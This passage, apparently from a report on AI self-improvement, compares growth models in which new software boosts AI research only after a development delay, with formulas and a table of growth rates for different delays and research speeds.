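The simulation also assumes that extra compute saves much more time than the normal distribution implies. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the pace of software progress is proportional to experimental compute raised to the power 0.3. Ten thousand times as much compute would therefore make progress 10,000^0.3, or about 16, times as fast, compared with 1.94 times in the simple model. Under their figures, speeding up researchers still helps more than adding researchers. Having 30 times as many makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the same number think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times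 as fast.

### Models with a fixed delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in its equations. In this model, a small improvement makes research more productive only once it reaches a successor system, and meanwhile further progress gets harder. The ratio of the first effect to the second is R, which is analogous to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

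Let h be the speed of research multiplied by the rate at which progress gets harder. The growth rate λ of a small improvement then satisfies

λ + h = h × R × e^(−λ × delay)

As research gets faster, h grows, and λ approaches ln R / delay. At this limit each cycle multiplies the improvement by R, and only a shorter cycle can make it grow faster. For R = 2, solving the equation gives these growth rates per year:

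| h (per year) | Half-year delay | Quarter-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 2.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.39 | 2.77 |

When research is slow, making it ten times as fast helps much more than halving the delay. Once h is 10, halving the delay helps more, raising the growth rate from 1.17 to 2.03, while another tenfold increase in h raises it to only 1.36. The delay covers the whole development cycle, including testing and deployment, so shorter training runs would reduce only part of it.

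The formula describes how fast a small extra improvement grows, not how fast capability can rise overall. Burtsev also simulated several scenarios with a half-year delay and different strengths of feedback. Without feedback, the system took 72 years to go from what he labels artificial general intelligence to what he labels superintelligence. With the strongest feedback, it took 0.45 years, which is less than the delay. He chose the two levels and the strength of feedback for illustration, so these times aren't forecasts, but the strongest-feedback scenario shows how much capability can rise within a single cycle.

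Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to a growth model that resembles Davidson and Houlden's. A, the level of AI software, determines the size of the AI research workforce. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, and new software strengthens the workforce only after a delay D:

rate of increase of A at time t = constant × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

In this equation, λ measures the returns to a larger workforce and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 16.65 months if there is no delay.

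With any fixed delay, however short, A stays finite at all times. During each period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on software that already existed when the period began, so the total can rise only by a finite amount. When λ is greater than β, growth is still extremely fast. The logarithm of A eventually doubles every

D × ln 2 / ln(λ/β)

With a three-month delay, this interval is 6.4 months. Software that had already improved 1,000-fold would be about a million times as good as at the start 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times as good after another 6.4 months. A nine-day delay would shorten the interval to 19 days. The model ignores limits on compute and data and sets no maximum on software quality, so it would stop being accurate long before software improved this much.

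Li, Gao and colleagues note that their proof applies only when all feedback passes through the delay. Improvements that need no training run, such as faster code or better tools for agents, could make the workforce more productive almost at once. The model would then need a second loop with a much shorter delay, and its behaviour would depend on how much that loop could improve the system before the next training run finished.
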